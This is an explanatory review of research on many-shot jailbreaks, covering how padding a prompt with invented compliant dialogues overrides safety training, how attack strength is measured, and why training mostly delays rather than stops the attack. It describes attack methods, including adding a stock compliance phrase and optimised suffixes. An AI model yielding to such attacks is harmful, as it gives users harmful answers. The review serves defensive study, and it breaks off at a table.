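# Training language models to resist many-shot jailbreaks: what it achieves and what risk remains

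## What a many-shot jailbreak is and how its strength is measured

In a many-shot jailbreak, an attacker fills a large language model's prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then puts a real request at the end. The model refuses when there are only a few examples, as its developer trained it to, but with hundreds it often continues the pattern and answers. Researchers already knew short versions of the attack. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) extended it to hundreds of examples and measured how its strength grows with length. Developers have since trained models to resist the attack, and its success rate has fallen, in some tests almost to zero. Whether that protection holds for even longer prompts is still disputed.

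### What the attack exploits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and the model's own reply counts towards the limit, according to Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation. At the start of 2023 a window held around 4,000 tokens, about the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language companion to the research paper. By April 2024 some held a million or more. Windows of about a million tokens are now ordinary. Current Claude models, including Fable 5.2, have them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. This growth matters because hundreds of questions with full answers don't fit in 4,000 tokens.

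In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training sets. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word without being told to. Each example in the prompt is called a "shot", hence the terms "few-shot" and "many-shot".

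Safety training works against this, mostly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model conversations with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods use a prompt format in which special markers separate the speakers. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that during training, text marked as the assistant's almost always shows good behaviour, while text marked as the user's can contain anything.

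In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker invents a long dialogue in which the assistant complies with every harmful request, then sends it as a single query. The examples make another harmful answer the natural continuation, while safety training makes a refusal likely. The outcome depends on which influence is stronger at a given number of examples, or "shots". The basic attack required access through a developer API, because the ChatGPT and Claude.ai apps of the time did not let users insert made-up dialogue histories.

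### Results on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model with ordinary safety training and nothing aimed at this attack in particular. They tested four kinds of harmful request. The percentages of harmful answers were:

| Shots | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
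| 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 13.7 |
| 128 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 | 28.9 |
| 205 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 39.1 |

Prompts with up to eight shots have almost no effect, so a developer who tested the model only on short prompts could reasonably have concluded that it was safe against examples of this kind. With more shots, the rate of harmful responses rises, starting at different points for different topics and much later for violent or hateful requests. Anil and colleagues tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau in the harmful response rate within that range.

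Milder misbehaviour took fewer examples. When the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked innocent questions, about 8 shots made Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. On yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave the malign answer nearly every time once the prompt contained more than about 128 examples, so the weakness was not specific to one company's training. These are all old models, and the figures don't measure how current systems behave.

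### Attack success rate

The percentages in the table are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. The judge, which decides whether an answer is harmful, may be a person, a search for telltale phrases, or another language model. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 as the judge, giving it about a dozen labelled examples, and checked it against 2,000 answers that people had labelled. It matched the human labels about 98% of the time.

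The judge is good, but its 2% error rate is larger than most of the figures in the top rows of the table. Those figures also move in steps of 0.39 percentage points, or one answer in 256, so the 0.4% for deceptive requests at one shot probably represents a single answer, which could be a real success or a judging error.

The measured success rate depends on the judge and the set of requests. A separate group within the same team repeated the test on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, with GPT-4 as the judge. At 128 shots the attack succeeded 31% of the time, near the bottom of the main experiment's 29% to 64% range for the same number of shots. Comparing the attack with others on the same benchmark is more informative than the 31% alone, because the best of the other methods that HarmBench's creators had tried on Claude 2.0 succeeded only 2% of the time.

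In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that two such rates can be compared only if both estimate the same underlying quantity and each measures it accurately. They argue that published comparisons often fail the first condition because researchers count differently. For example, if an attack works 5% of the time and the attacker gets ten independent tries, at least one succeeds about 40% of the time, and a paper could report either figure as the success rate. Settings also matter, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) studies how choices about attempts and aggregation change the conclusions people draw within a single benchmark. The difference between a 5% rate in one paper and a 10% rate in another therefore means very little. For a training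 defence, the trustworthy comparison is between the same model before and after training, on the same prompts and with the same judge.

### Negative log-likelihood

Success rates are a poor measure of changes in an attack's strength when successes are rare. Suppose that extra shots raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The attack is now a hundred times stronger, but a test with 256 prompts would almost certainly produce zero successes in both cases.

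To detect changes of that kind, researchers use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token. They take an existing harmful answer and compute how likely the model is to produce it, instead of waiting for the model to write one. They multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, take the natural logarithm and reverse the sign, which gives the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 has a total probability of 0.05 and an NLL of about 3. In the example of the rare successes, if the harmful answer were a single word, its NLL would fall from 13.8 to 9.2, which is easy to detect.

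Anil and colleagues average this quantity over many requests and many sets of examples:

NLL = average of −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

The pairs q₁, a₁ to qₙ, aₙ are the n shots, q\* is the final request, and a\* is the fixed harmful answer to it. The calculation takes little compute because one pass through a long prompt gives a value for every number of shots up to n. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which the team could not get for Google DeepMind's models, so it left them out.

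A higher NLL is safer because it means the model assigns the harmful answer a lower probability. The papers describe this inconsistently. Anil and colleagues describe the same gain in safety as a lower intercept in one caption and a higher intercept in their main text. Ackerman and Panickssery report the slopes of their lines as negative numbers, so a value nearer zero means a flatter, safer line. They also average the NLL per token, whereas Anil and colleagues sum it over the whole answer, so the two papers' numbers are on different scales.

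NLL measures the probability of one particular text, which can be far lower than the probability that the model complies. A request for instructions has an enormous number of possible harmful answers that differ in wording, order and detail. If a model complies half the time, that 50% probability is divided among all of them. In the Claude 2.0 results, the NLL of the fixed answers to the four kinds of harmful request ran from about 560 down to about 400. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point, yet at 64 shots the model gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of the prompts.

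Most of such a sum has little to do with the decision to comply. A model usually shows in its opening words whether it is refusing or helping, and the terms for the hundreds of tokens that follow mainly reflect how predictable the wording is. NLL can therefore change even when the attack's success rate doesn't. For example, training that changed a model's style, say towards shorter answers, could raise the NLL of an old, long-winded harmful text without making the model refuse more often. Ackerman and Panickssery seem right to call NLL a "proxy" for the probability of a bad response. On yes/no questions, the harmful answer is only about a word long, so its probability is close to the chance of compliance. On anything longer, NLL is useful for showing the direction and shape of a change, but measuring how often the attack works requires sampled answers.

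### The power law

When Anil and colleagues plotted NLL against the number of shots, the points followed a simple curve on every kind of misbehaviour they tried:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, and C, α and K are constants that the researchers fit to the data. At one shot, n^(−α) equals 1, so the NLL is C + K. The exponent α sets how quickly the first term, Cn^(−α), shrinks as n grows. Halving that term takes four times as many shots when α is 0.5 and sixteen times as many when α is 0.25. As the term approaches zero, the NLL approaches K, and it never falls below K however many shots the attacker adds.

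Researchers draw the curve on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line. Researchers call its height, which depends on C, the "intercept" and its steepness, which depends on α, the "slope". If K is positive, the line bends and levels out as it nears the floor.

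We can use invented numbers to show how each constant moves the line. We start with a model with C = 100, α = 0.5 and K = 0, change one constant at a time, and assume that the attack starts to work when the NLL falls to 12.5.

| | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | 64 shots | 256 shots | Shots needed to reach 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 64 |
| C rises to 200 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 256 |
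| α falls to 0.25 | 100 | 71 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 4,096 |
| K rises to 20 | 120 | 70 | 45 | 32.5 | 26.3 | never |

Doubling C raises the whole line by the same distance without changing its slope, so the attacker needs four times as many shots to succeed as before. Halving α does not change the one-shot value but raises the rest of the line, so the advantage over the starting model grows with every added shot. Raising K has little effect on short prompts but sets a floor that the curve cannot fall below, however many shots the attacker uses.

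How much a higher C delays the attack also depends on α. Doubling C multiplies the required shots by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 1,024 when α is 0.1. When α is small, even a modest increase in C can mean the attack needs more shots than the context window can hold, though a longer window could make it possible again. Anil and colleagues found that attackers can lower C again by adding another known jailbreak to the examples. They therefore regard a lower α or a higher K as the mark of a lasting defence, but in their experiments training mainly raised C.

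They also observed both kinds of movement in real models. Changing the speaker labels in the invented dialogue shifted the line's height but barely changed its slope. Among models of different sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones had larger exponents on many tasks, so each added example affected them more.

For long answers, the fitted floor, K, can be well above zero even in a model with no protection left, because a model that complied every time would still not reproduce one given paragraph word for word. A raised floor helps only if attacks fail at that level of NLL, and checking this requires sampling answers and judging them.

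The formula is also a summary of data and may not hold outside the range it was fitted to. Its first term becomes infinite at zero shots, so Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, whose extra constant n_c keeps the curve finite there. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the power law and the bounded version with an S-shaped logistic curve and a curve they derived from probability theory. On seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of all four lay between 0.160 and 0.168 of the mean value, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

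The curves differed more in how well they predicted new points. Arora and colleagues tested this on small models they had trained on artificial data, fitting each curve to the first 5% of the points and using it to forecast the rest. The worst forecast had more than twice the error of the best, and the power law had the second-lowest error. So measurements at a few dozen shots can be consistent with several different forecasts for a few thousand. Forecasts may also fail near the end of a model's context window, where many of the models that Arora and colleagues tested got worse. The team discarded the last tenth of every window for that reason.

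### The same curve on harmless tasks

The formula also fits harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues tested the model underlying Claude 2.0, before its fine-tuning, on six ordinary question-answering datasets that cover logic, trivia and common sense. As they added examples, the NLL of the expected answers fell along power laws much like those of the attack. Anthropic therefore describes many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning. That would also explain why larger models are often easier to attack, since they tend to be better at learning from examples.

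Anil and colleagues call their result only "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related, since two curves can have the same shape without a common cause. Arora and colleagues add a little more evidence. They measured reasoning benchmarks and a many-shot attack on the same set of models, and the same few formulas described both about equally well. More examples do not always help on harmless tasks. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), which studies tasks where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, cites recent findings that the benefit is inconsistent, especially in smaller models, where surplus examples can add noise and dilute the informative ones.

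If the two abilities share machinery inside the model, a defence against many-shot jailbreaks can also damage the model's ability to learn from harmless examples. Suppose a company puts two hundred customer messages into a prompt, each with the label its staff gave it, and asks the model to label the next one. The company and a many-shot attacker both rely on the model following the pattern in the prompt. Training that flattened the curve by making the model ignore examples in general would stop the attacker, but it would also make the company's prompt useless. The training has to lower α for harmful answers without changing it for other answers, so researchers testing such a defence also need to check that the model still learns from harmless examples.

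## The 2024 Anthropic experiments: training raised the number of examples needed

In the same 2024 paper, Anil and colleagues tried to remove the weakness, first with ordinary safety training and then by training on many-shot attacks. They measured the NLL of harmful answers at several points during training. Training raised the intercept every time, so an attacker needed more examples to make a harmful answer as likely as before. But it left the slope almost unchanged, so each added example still made the harmful answer more likely.

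### Ordinary safety training

The simplest remedy would be more of the training that developers already do. To test this, the team tracked the curve during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which used general conversations between people and an assistant. They measured it on the insults task at five points in each phase, and on deceptive requests at three points in the reinforcement learning.

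The whole line rose as training went on. On the insults task, the plotted values ranged from roughly 100 to 120 during supervised training and from roughly 100 to 160 during reinforcement learning, where the paper calls the rise "dramatic". The exponent did not fall in either phase. Anil and colleagues concluded that simply scaling up this kind of training would not protect a model at every prompt length.

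The formula for the curve shows what such a result means. If training raises C to C′ and leaves α and K alone, the NLL of the harmful answer goes up by

(C′ − C) n^(−α)

and this gain shrinks as the number of shots, n, grows. Suppose that α is 0.25 and the gain at one shot is 20. Training has then made the harmful answer about 485 million times less likely. At 16 shots the gain is 10, which is a factor of about 22,000, and at 256 shots it is 5, a factor of about 150. So two lines can look parallel on log-log axes while the protection that separates them wears away.

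For ordinary training, sampled answers point the same way, since Claude 2.0 had already gone through it when the long attacks succeeded.

### Ruling out a change in confidence

NLL can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, and reinforcement learning supplies an obvious candidate. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

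P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A lower T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Reinforcement learning can have much the same effect without changing T, by widening the differences between the scores. The NLL of nearly any text the model would not have written itself then goes up, whether the text is harmful or not.

The effect can be large. When a model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 4, the lower-scoring token has a probability of 1.8% and an NLL of 4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 0.03% and its NLL is 8. Over a hundred-token answer, such changes could add a lot to the total NLL even if the model were no more inclined to refuse.

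To test this explanation, Anil and colleagues recalculated Claude 2.0's NLL on the insults task at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. If reinforcement learning had only sharpened the model's probabilities, a higher temperature should have undone most of the rise in NLL. The line did come down, and was lowest at 1.3, but the drop was small compared with the rise during reinforcement learning. Sharpening therefore explains only a small part of the higher intercept.

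The check covers only a uniform change in confidence. A change in the style of the model's answers can also raise the NLL, and no single temperature setting would reveal it.

### Supervised training on attacks

The team next put many-shot attacks into the training data. Each training prompt contained a set of example questions and answers followed by a final question, and the model learned to give a safe answer to that final question. The examples came in four kinds:

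| Example questions | Example answers | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | An assistant giving ordinary help |
| Harmless | Harmful | An assistant misbehaving towards people who asked innocent questions |
| Harmful | Harmless | An assistant handling harmful requests safely |
| Harmful | Harmful | The standard many-shot jailbreak |

Anil and colleagues paired each of the four kinds with both a harmless and a harmful final question, and trained the model to answer safely in all eight combinations.

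The stated aim was a model that answers safely whatever its prompt contains and can still process long prompts. The variety in the training data serves both purposes. Some of the dialogues full of harmful answers ended with an innocent question and a normal reply, so the model had to attend to the final question. If every long dialogue had ended in a refusal, the model could have learned to refuse after any long dialogue.

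The harmless pairs came from a dataset for training models to be helpful, and the harmful questions with safe answers came from a similar dataset for harmlessness. The team got the harmful answers from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no harmlessness training.

Training prompts had 1 to 10 shots, and test prompts had 1 to 30. The team tested the model before the training and again after about 134 million, 268 million, 536 million and 1.07 billion tokens. The amount of training doubled from each of these later tests to the next, so a slow flattening of the slope had a good chance of showing up.

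The team tested four combinations of examples and final question, each time measuring the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer that continued the pattern in the examples. For instance, they measured the NLL of a harmful answer to a harmful question when the examples gave harmful answers to such questions, and of a safe answer when the examples gave safe ones. If the NLL fell as the number of examples increased, the examples were still influencing the model.

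For both kinds of harmful pattern, the result matched that of ordinary training. The intercept rose with more training, and the exponent was "largely unaffected". Even after a billion tokens of training to answer safely, adding harmful examples to the prompt made a harmful answer more likely at about the same rate as before.

### Harmless examples stopped mattering

By contrast, the slope of the curves for safe answers went to zero with enough training, so adding more examples of good behaviour to the prompt no longer made a good answer more likely.

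The model could still learn from examples, since harmful ones in the same format as the harmless ones changed its predictions. Anil and colleagues explain the flat curves by saying that the network had already learned the distribution of harmless answers in training, so more harmless examples added nothing.

The flat curve need not be a loss, since a model that already gives good answers doesn't need examples of them. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model could still learn an unfamiliar harmless task from its prompt, such as sorting customer messages by a company's own labels, because all four test combinations used the kinds of questions and answers found in the training data.

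### Reinforcement learning on attacks

Reinforcement learning penalises a bad answer directly whenever an attack succeeds during training, which supervised training of this kind never does. It was therefore reasonable to expect that reinforcement learning might work where supervised training had failed.

Anil and colleagues took a standard mix of training prompts and replaced the harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. A preference model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer, scored the model's answers. They started from a snapshot of a smaller Claude 2.0 model, saved before its reinforcement learning, because the attack might still work on it and produce harmful answers for training to penalise. In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, they called this model Claude Instant.

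They tested the model every 50 steps up to step 200. The intercept for harmful answers rose again, and the exponent again stayed the same. They also raised the share of attack prompts in the training mix to as much as half and saw no qualitative difference, so it is unlikely that the method failed merely because other training data had diluted the attacks.

The length of the training attacks may have mattered more. Training can only penalise harmful answers that the model produces. Once the model refused nearly every 10-shot attack, there would have been few harmful answers left to penalise, and the training would not have acted directly on its behaviour at 100 shots.

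Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning also raised the NLL of harmless answers. Anil and colleagues suggest that the general examples of helpful behaviour in the training mix had moved the model's way of answering away from the fixed answers used for testing. If so, the same drift probably accounts for part of the rise in NLL for harmful answers, so the higher intercept overstates how much safer the model had become.

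The drift also casts doubt on the slope. A many-shot prompt shows the model the wording of the test answers as well as their content, so some of the fall in NLL could come from the model picking up the wording. But after reinforcement learning, the model's wording had also moved away from the harmless test answers, so harmless examples should have helped it recover that wording. The slope for harmless answers still went to nearly zero, as it had in supervised training. The slope for harmful answers therefore probably reflects more than style.

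### The floor

A defence could also work by raising the floor, K, but Anil and colleagues report in a footnote that neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning changed K significantly.

Tests of up to 30 shots are weak evidence about K, because K describes what happens when the number of shots is very large. Two invented curves illustrate the difficulty:

| | 1 shot | 5 shots | 30 shots | 1,000 shots | Limit with unlimited shots |
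|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 n^(−0.2) + 200 | 300 | 272 | 251 | 225 | 200 |
| 300 n^(−0.053) | 300 | 275 | 251 | 208 | 0 |

Between 1 and 30 shots the curves differ by at most about 3, and measurement noise could easily lead a researcher to mistake one for the other. At 1,000 shots they differ by 17, which makes the harmful answer about 24 million times more likely under the curve with no floor. The exponents, 0.2 and 0.053, also differ by a factor of nearly four, so an estimate of the slope depends on what the researcher assumes about the floor. The experiments show that training did not visibly bend the curve within 30 shots, but they can't establish where the curve ends up beyond that.

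### How well the evidence supports the conclusion

Anil and colleagues concluded that none of the training methods they studied gave "long-term relief" from the attack. In Anthropic's plain-language summary, they wrote that fine-tuning a model to refuse such attacks "merely delayed the jailbreak" and that the harmful outputs "eventually appeared".

For models trained on attacks, the paper shows that the harmful answer was still getting likelier at 30 shots, three times the longest trained length, with no sign of slowing down. It doesn't show these models producing harmful answers under a long attack, because it reports only NLL curves for fixed answers, with no success rates from sampled ones. The curves also stop at 30 shots, and even Claude 2.0, which had no special protection, gave harmful answers to only 4% to 18% of the prompts at 32 shots, depending on the topic.

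For the trained models, extending that line to hundreds of shots is a guess, though a reasonable one. The power law held over that range for several kinds of misbehaviour in models without the special training, and nothing in the results suggests that training on attacks changes the shape of the curve at higher shot counts.

The experiments also used old models, from the Claude 2.0 generation of 2023, and the targeted reinforcement learning used a smaller one. Larger models in that family learned faster from examples, so the slope might be harder to reduce in a larger model. But developers have since changed their training methods a good deal, and these experiments only tested additions to the methods of the time.

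Anil and colleagues say that "qualitative changes" to the training process might work better, although they expect such changes to be hard to make without damaging the model in other ways. Ackerman and Panickssery (a co-author of the 2024 paper) later reported training that did flatten the slope of a Llama model. The 2024 team had more success with warnings placed around the prompt, which left the model's weights unchanged and cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

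"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also concedes that a higher intercept may be enough in practice if a successful attack no longer fits in the context window. A developer who cares only about its current model could accept that as a solution.

They doubt it because attackers can combine methods. In tests on requests about illegal or regulated goods, they added a stock phrase to every example in which the assistant agrees to help, and the chance of a harmful answer rose at every prompt length they tested. They also tried appending to each question a 20-token string that a search program had optimised to make compliance more likely, but this worked less reliably. The string had a very large effect on a prompt with no examples but a much smaller one on long prompts, perhaps because it worked only in certain positions. The stock phrase result alone shows that an intercept measured on the plain attack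 overstates the protection against a determined attacker. The team ran these tests on Claude 2.0 without the targeted training, so it is unknown how much of the gain from that training would survive such a combination.

### Tests on newer models

More recent experiments give some idea of which findings carry over. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used up to 128 examples and sampled the models' answers to 1,404 harmful requests, drawing two different sets of examples for each request. They used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals and counted every other answer as compliance.

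In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose as harmful examples made up a larger share of the prompt. Ordinary safety training had therefore not removed the weakness from these newer models, which agrees with the 2024 result.

Dai and Patel also mixed harmless and harmful examples in one prompt, which the 2024 tests had not done. The assistant does what the user asks in both kinds of example, so if models learned only a general habit of complying, harmless examples should have helped an attacker as much as harmful ones. They did not in any of the four models. Adding harmless examples reduced compliance with harmful requests in Llama and Gemma, made no significant difference in OLMo, and raised compliance very slightly in GPT-OSS.

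OLMo's developers have released copies of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could repeat the test on each. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. In their statistical model, going from no harmless examples to 31 multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.4. The effect was no longer detectable after the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, compliance was lower overall and harmless examples had no significant effect.

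So a later stage of ordinary training can change how a model responds to what is in its prompt, as well as raise the intercept. In OLMo, however, the change was in the response to harmless examples, and harmful ones still raised compliance in the finished model. Because each stage built on the one before, the comparison also doesn't show whether preference optimization alone would have had the same effect.

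The compliance rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, stayed low with up to 128 examples, regardless of their mix or order. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically to resist many-shot attacks. If they are right, such training can remain effective with many more examples than the 30 used in the 2024 tests.

However, a low, steady compliance rate does not prove that the slope is flat. Attack success rates on Claude 2.0 also stayed close to zero up to eight shots, while the NLL of its harmful answers was already falling. GPT-OSS may have an intercept so high that 128 examples are too few to overcome it. There is a faint sign that the examples had some influence. The share of harmful ones made a small but statistically significant difference to its answers, and the evidence for that difference was by far the strongest at 128 examples. Since the model's weights are public, researchers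 could find out which explanation is right by measuring its NLL directly or attacking it with longer prompts.

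## Why training can lower a behaviour's starting probability without stopping its return

In the 2024 experiments, training made harmful answers less likely at first but barely changed how fast they became more likely as examples were added to the prompt. To explain this, Arora and colleagues treat the examples as evidence about which behaviour the model should continue. They suggest that safety training mostly lowers the odds of the harmful behaviour before the model sees any evidence. If they are right, enough examples will always bring the behaviour back.

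### Examples as evidence

Suppose a model can continue a dialogue in one of two ways, safely or harmfully. The prior is the probability of the harmful behaviour before the model has read any examples. The likelihood is the probability that a given behaviour would produce the examples in the prompt. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, which is the probability of the harmful behaviour once the model has read the examples. With odds, the rule is a simple multiplication:

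posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under harmful behaviour ÷ likelihood under safe behaviour)

A dialogue full of harmful answers is much more likely under the harmful behaviour than under the safe one, so each additional example multiplies the odds of the harmful behaviour by a number above 1.

From this rule, Arora and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that the next answer is harmful after n shots. Their law covers any number of behaviours. For two, it is

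P(harmful answer) = [ρ H^(En+1) + (1 − ρ) S^(En+1)] / [ρ H^(En) + (1 − ρ) S^(En)]

Here ρ is the prior of the harmful behaviour. H is the probability of a harmful answer under the harmful behaviour, and S is its probability under the safe one. E is an efficiency coefficient, which sets how strongly the model reacts to each example. (The paper calls it K, which would clash with the floor of the power law.)

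As n grows, the terms with S approach zero and the formula approaches H. So H is the upper limit on the attack's success, and −ln H corresponds to the floor in a plot of NLL. Lowering ρ does not change that limit and only increases the n needed to get close to it.

The law includes E because real models react to examples far more weakly than an ideal learner would. Suppose the harmful behaviour produces a harmful answer 90% of the time and the safe behaviour produces one 0.1% of the time. With E at 1, a single harmful example would multiply the odds of the harmful behaviour by 900, and three would outweigh a prior of one in a million. With E at 0.1, each example would only about double the odds.

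The derivation assumes that every example in the prompt is identical, so E also has to account for the variety of examples in a real attack. More importantly, it uses the same H and S for the examples in the prompt and for the answers the model writes. Under this law, a model can't predict harmful dialogues from its users while refusing to write such answers itself, which is what a developer would like to teach it.

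### Twenty shots or forty

If a harmful behaviour has starting odds of one in a million and each shot doubles the odds, about 20 shots bring them to even, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If training cuts the starting odds to one in a trillion but each shot still doubles them, reaching even odds takes about 40 shots, because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

| Shots | Probability of harmful behaviour, starting at one in a million | Starting at one in a trillion |
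|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 52% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

At 20 shots, the extra training makes the difference between a coin toss and almost nothing. At 50 shots, it makes no practical difference. In general,

break-even number of shots = ln(1 / starting odds) / ln(factor per shot)

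The starting odds enter only through their logarithm, which is why a millionfold improvement buys just 20 shots.

Enough shots will bring the behaviour back unless its starting probability is exactly zero or the shots carry no evidence for it. Training is unlikely to reduce that probability to zero, because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so no text is strictly impossible for a language model. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, likewise assume that, in models that read both images and text, alignment shrinks the prior of the harmful mode but leaves it above zero.

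A harmful example provides no evidence when it is equally likely under both behaviours. Training on many-shot attacks might bring the model close to this condition if it learned that a pasted dialogue shows only what a user typed, not how the assistant behaves. In the Bayesian law, E would then fall towards zero and the curve would flatten.

### Suppressing a behaviour in small models

Arora and colleagues tested the idea on small models whose training data they controlled completely. They generated strings of symbols from five random sources (hidden Markov models), each with its own rules for which symbols tend to follow which. They then trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on an equal mix of strings from the five sources. Each test prompt contained a series of short sequences from a single source, and the team measured how well the model predicted the last symbol of each sequence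 as examples accumulated. The main comparisons used models with 3 to 16 layers and 22 to 114 million parameters.

The sources had equal shares in the training data, so the fitted priors should have been equal. They were roughly equal, especially with longer sequences, which is some evidence that the constants measure what they are named for. E was generally higher for deeper models and for longer, more informative examples.

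Next, to simulate safety training, the team fine-tuned each model on just one of the five sources, varying the amount of training by a factor of 100. They then gave it examples from the other four sources, which the training was meant to suppress. The fitted prior jumped towards the favoured source once fine-tuning passed a certain amount, which was higher for larger models.

An earlier version of the paper drew a stronger conclusion about size, because fine-tuning seemed to change what small models had learned about the sources much sooner than what large models had learned. But the team had trained every model for the same number of steps, and the small models had not finished learning. When the team repeated the experiment with equal computing power for each model, this difference largely disappeared, although the prior still moved more slowly in the larger models. The largest model was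 only about five times the size of the smallest, so the trend is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

Heavy fine-tuning shifted the prior and also lowered the fitted probabilities that the models would approach with unlimited examples of an abandoned source (H in the two-behaviour formula). With that many examples, the model could still identify the source, but it had become worse at predicting it. An account in which fine-tuning changes only the prior therefore fits light fine-tuning better than heavy fine-tuning. This is mildly encouraging for safety trainers, since enough training can lower the maximum probability that a behaviour approaches, as well as increase the number of examples needed to approach it.

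Direct preference optimization (DPO) had a stronger effect. It trained the models to prefer sequences from the favoured source over sequences from the others, and a small amount of this training suppressed the other sources so thoroughly that examples in the prompt could not bring them back. However, the models had a context window of only 1,024 symbols, so longer prompts might have done so.

More DPO also lowered the probability of the favoured source, and eventually the models stopped learning from examples in any regular way. None of the formulas fit the resulting curves well. DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected outputs, but both can become less likely in the process. Arora and colleagues attribute the collapse to this known weakness. The equivalent in a chatbot would be a model that resists the attack but gets worse at its ordinary work.

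### Llama before and after instruction tuning

For a realistic comparison, Arora and colleagues fitted the law to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Base was only pretrained on large amounts of text, while Instruct was further trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The tests included the yes/no personality questions and a new many-shot attack built from HarmBench requests. An uncensored model, WizardLM-13B, wrote the harmful answers, and the team made each one begin with "Here is how". They measured the probability of that opening instead of paying for a judge.

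These are the fitted constants. The personality tests have two ceilings each, because the team modelled answers with the trait and answers without it.

| Test | E, Base | E, Instruct | Ceiling H, Base | Ceiling H, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61 and 0.62 | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53 and 0.62 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
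| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 0.99 and 1.00 |

The Instruct model had a lower prior probability for the unsafe behaviours, but their posterior probability still rose to near certainty as examples accumulated. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

The table doesn't support the word "merely", because if training had changed only the prior, the ceiling and E would have stayed about the same. On the HarmBench attack, the ceiling fell by more than half and E more than doubled. On the personality tests, the ceiling rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1 and E fell by more than half.

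What did change is harder to determine. The evidence in one shot depends on both E and the ratio of H to S, so a higher E alone doesn't prove that Instruct learned faster from harmful examples. Base also got worse on some tasks as prompts grew longer, and because the law can't represent such a decline, Base's constants are probably distorted. The HarmBench ceiling applies only to a single opening phrase, so a model that complied in different words would have a low ceiling without being any safer.

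The comparison shows that this round of instruction tuning did not stop the behaviour from returning. This was clearest on the personality tests, where Instruct gave the demonstrated answer almost every time when the prompt contained enough examples.

### How well the law fits

The main rival is the power law. For their forecasts on synthetic data, Arora and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 5% to 50% of each curve. Averaged over the five model sizes, the errors, as a fraction of the mean value, were:

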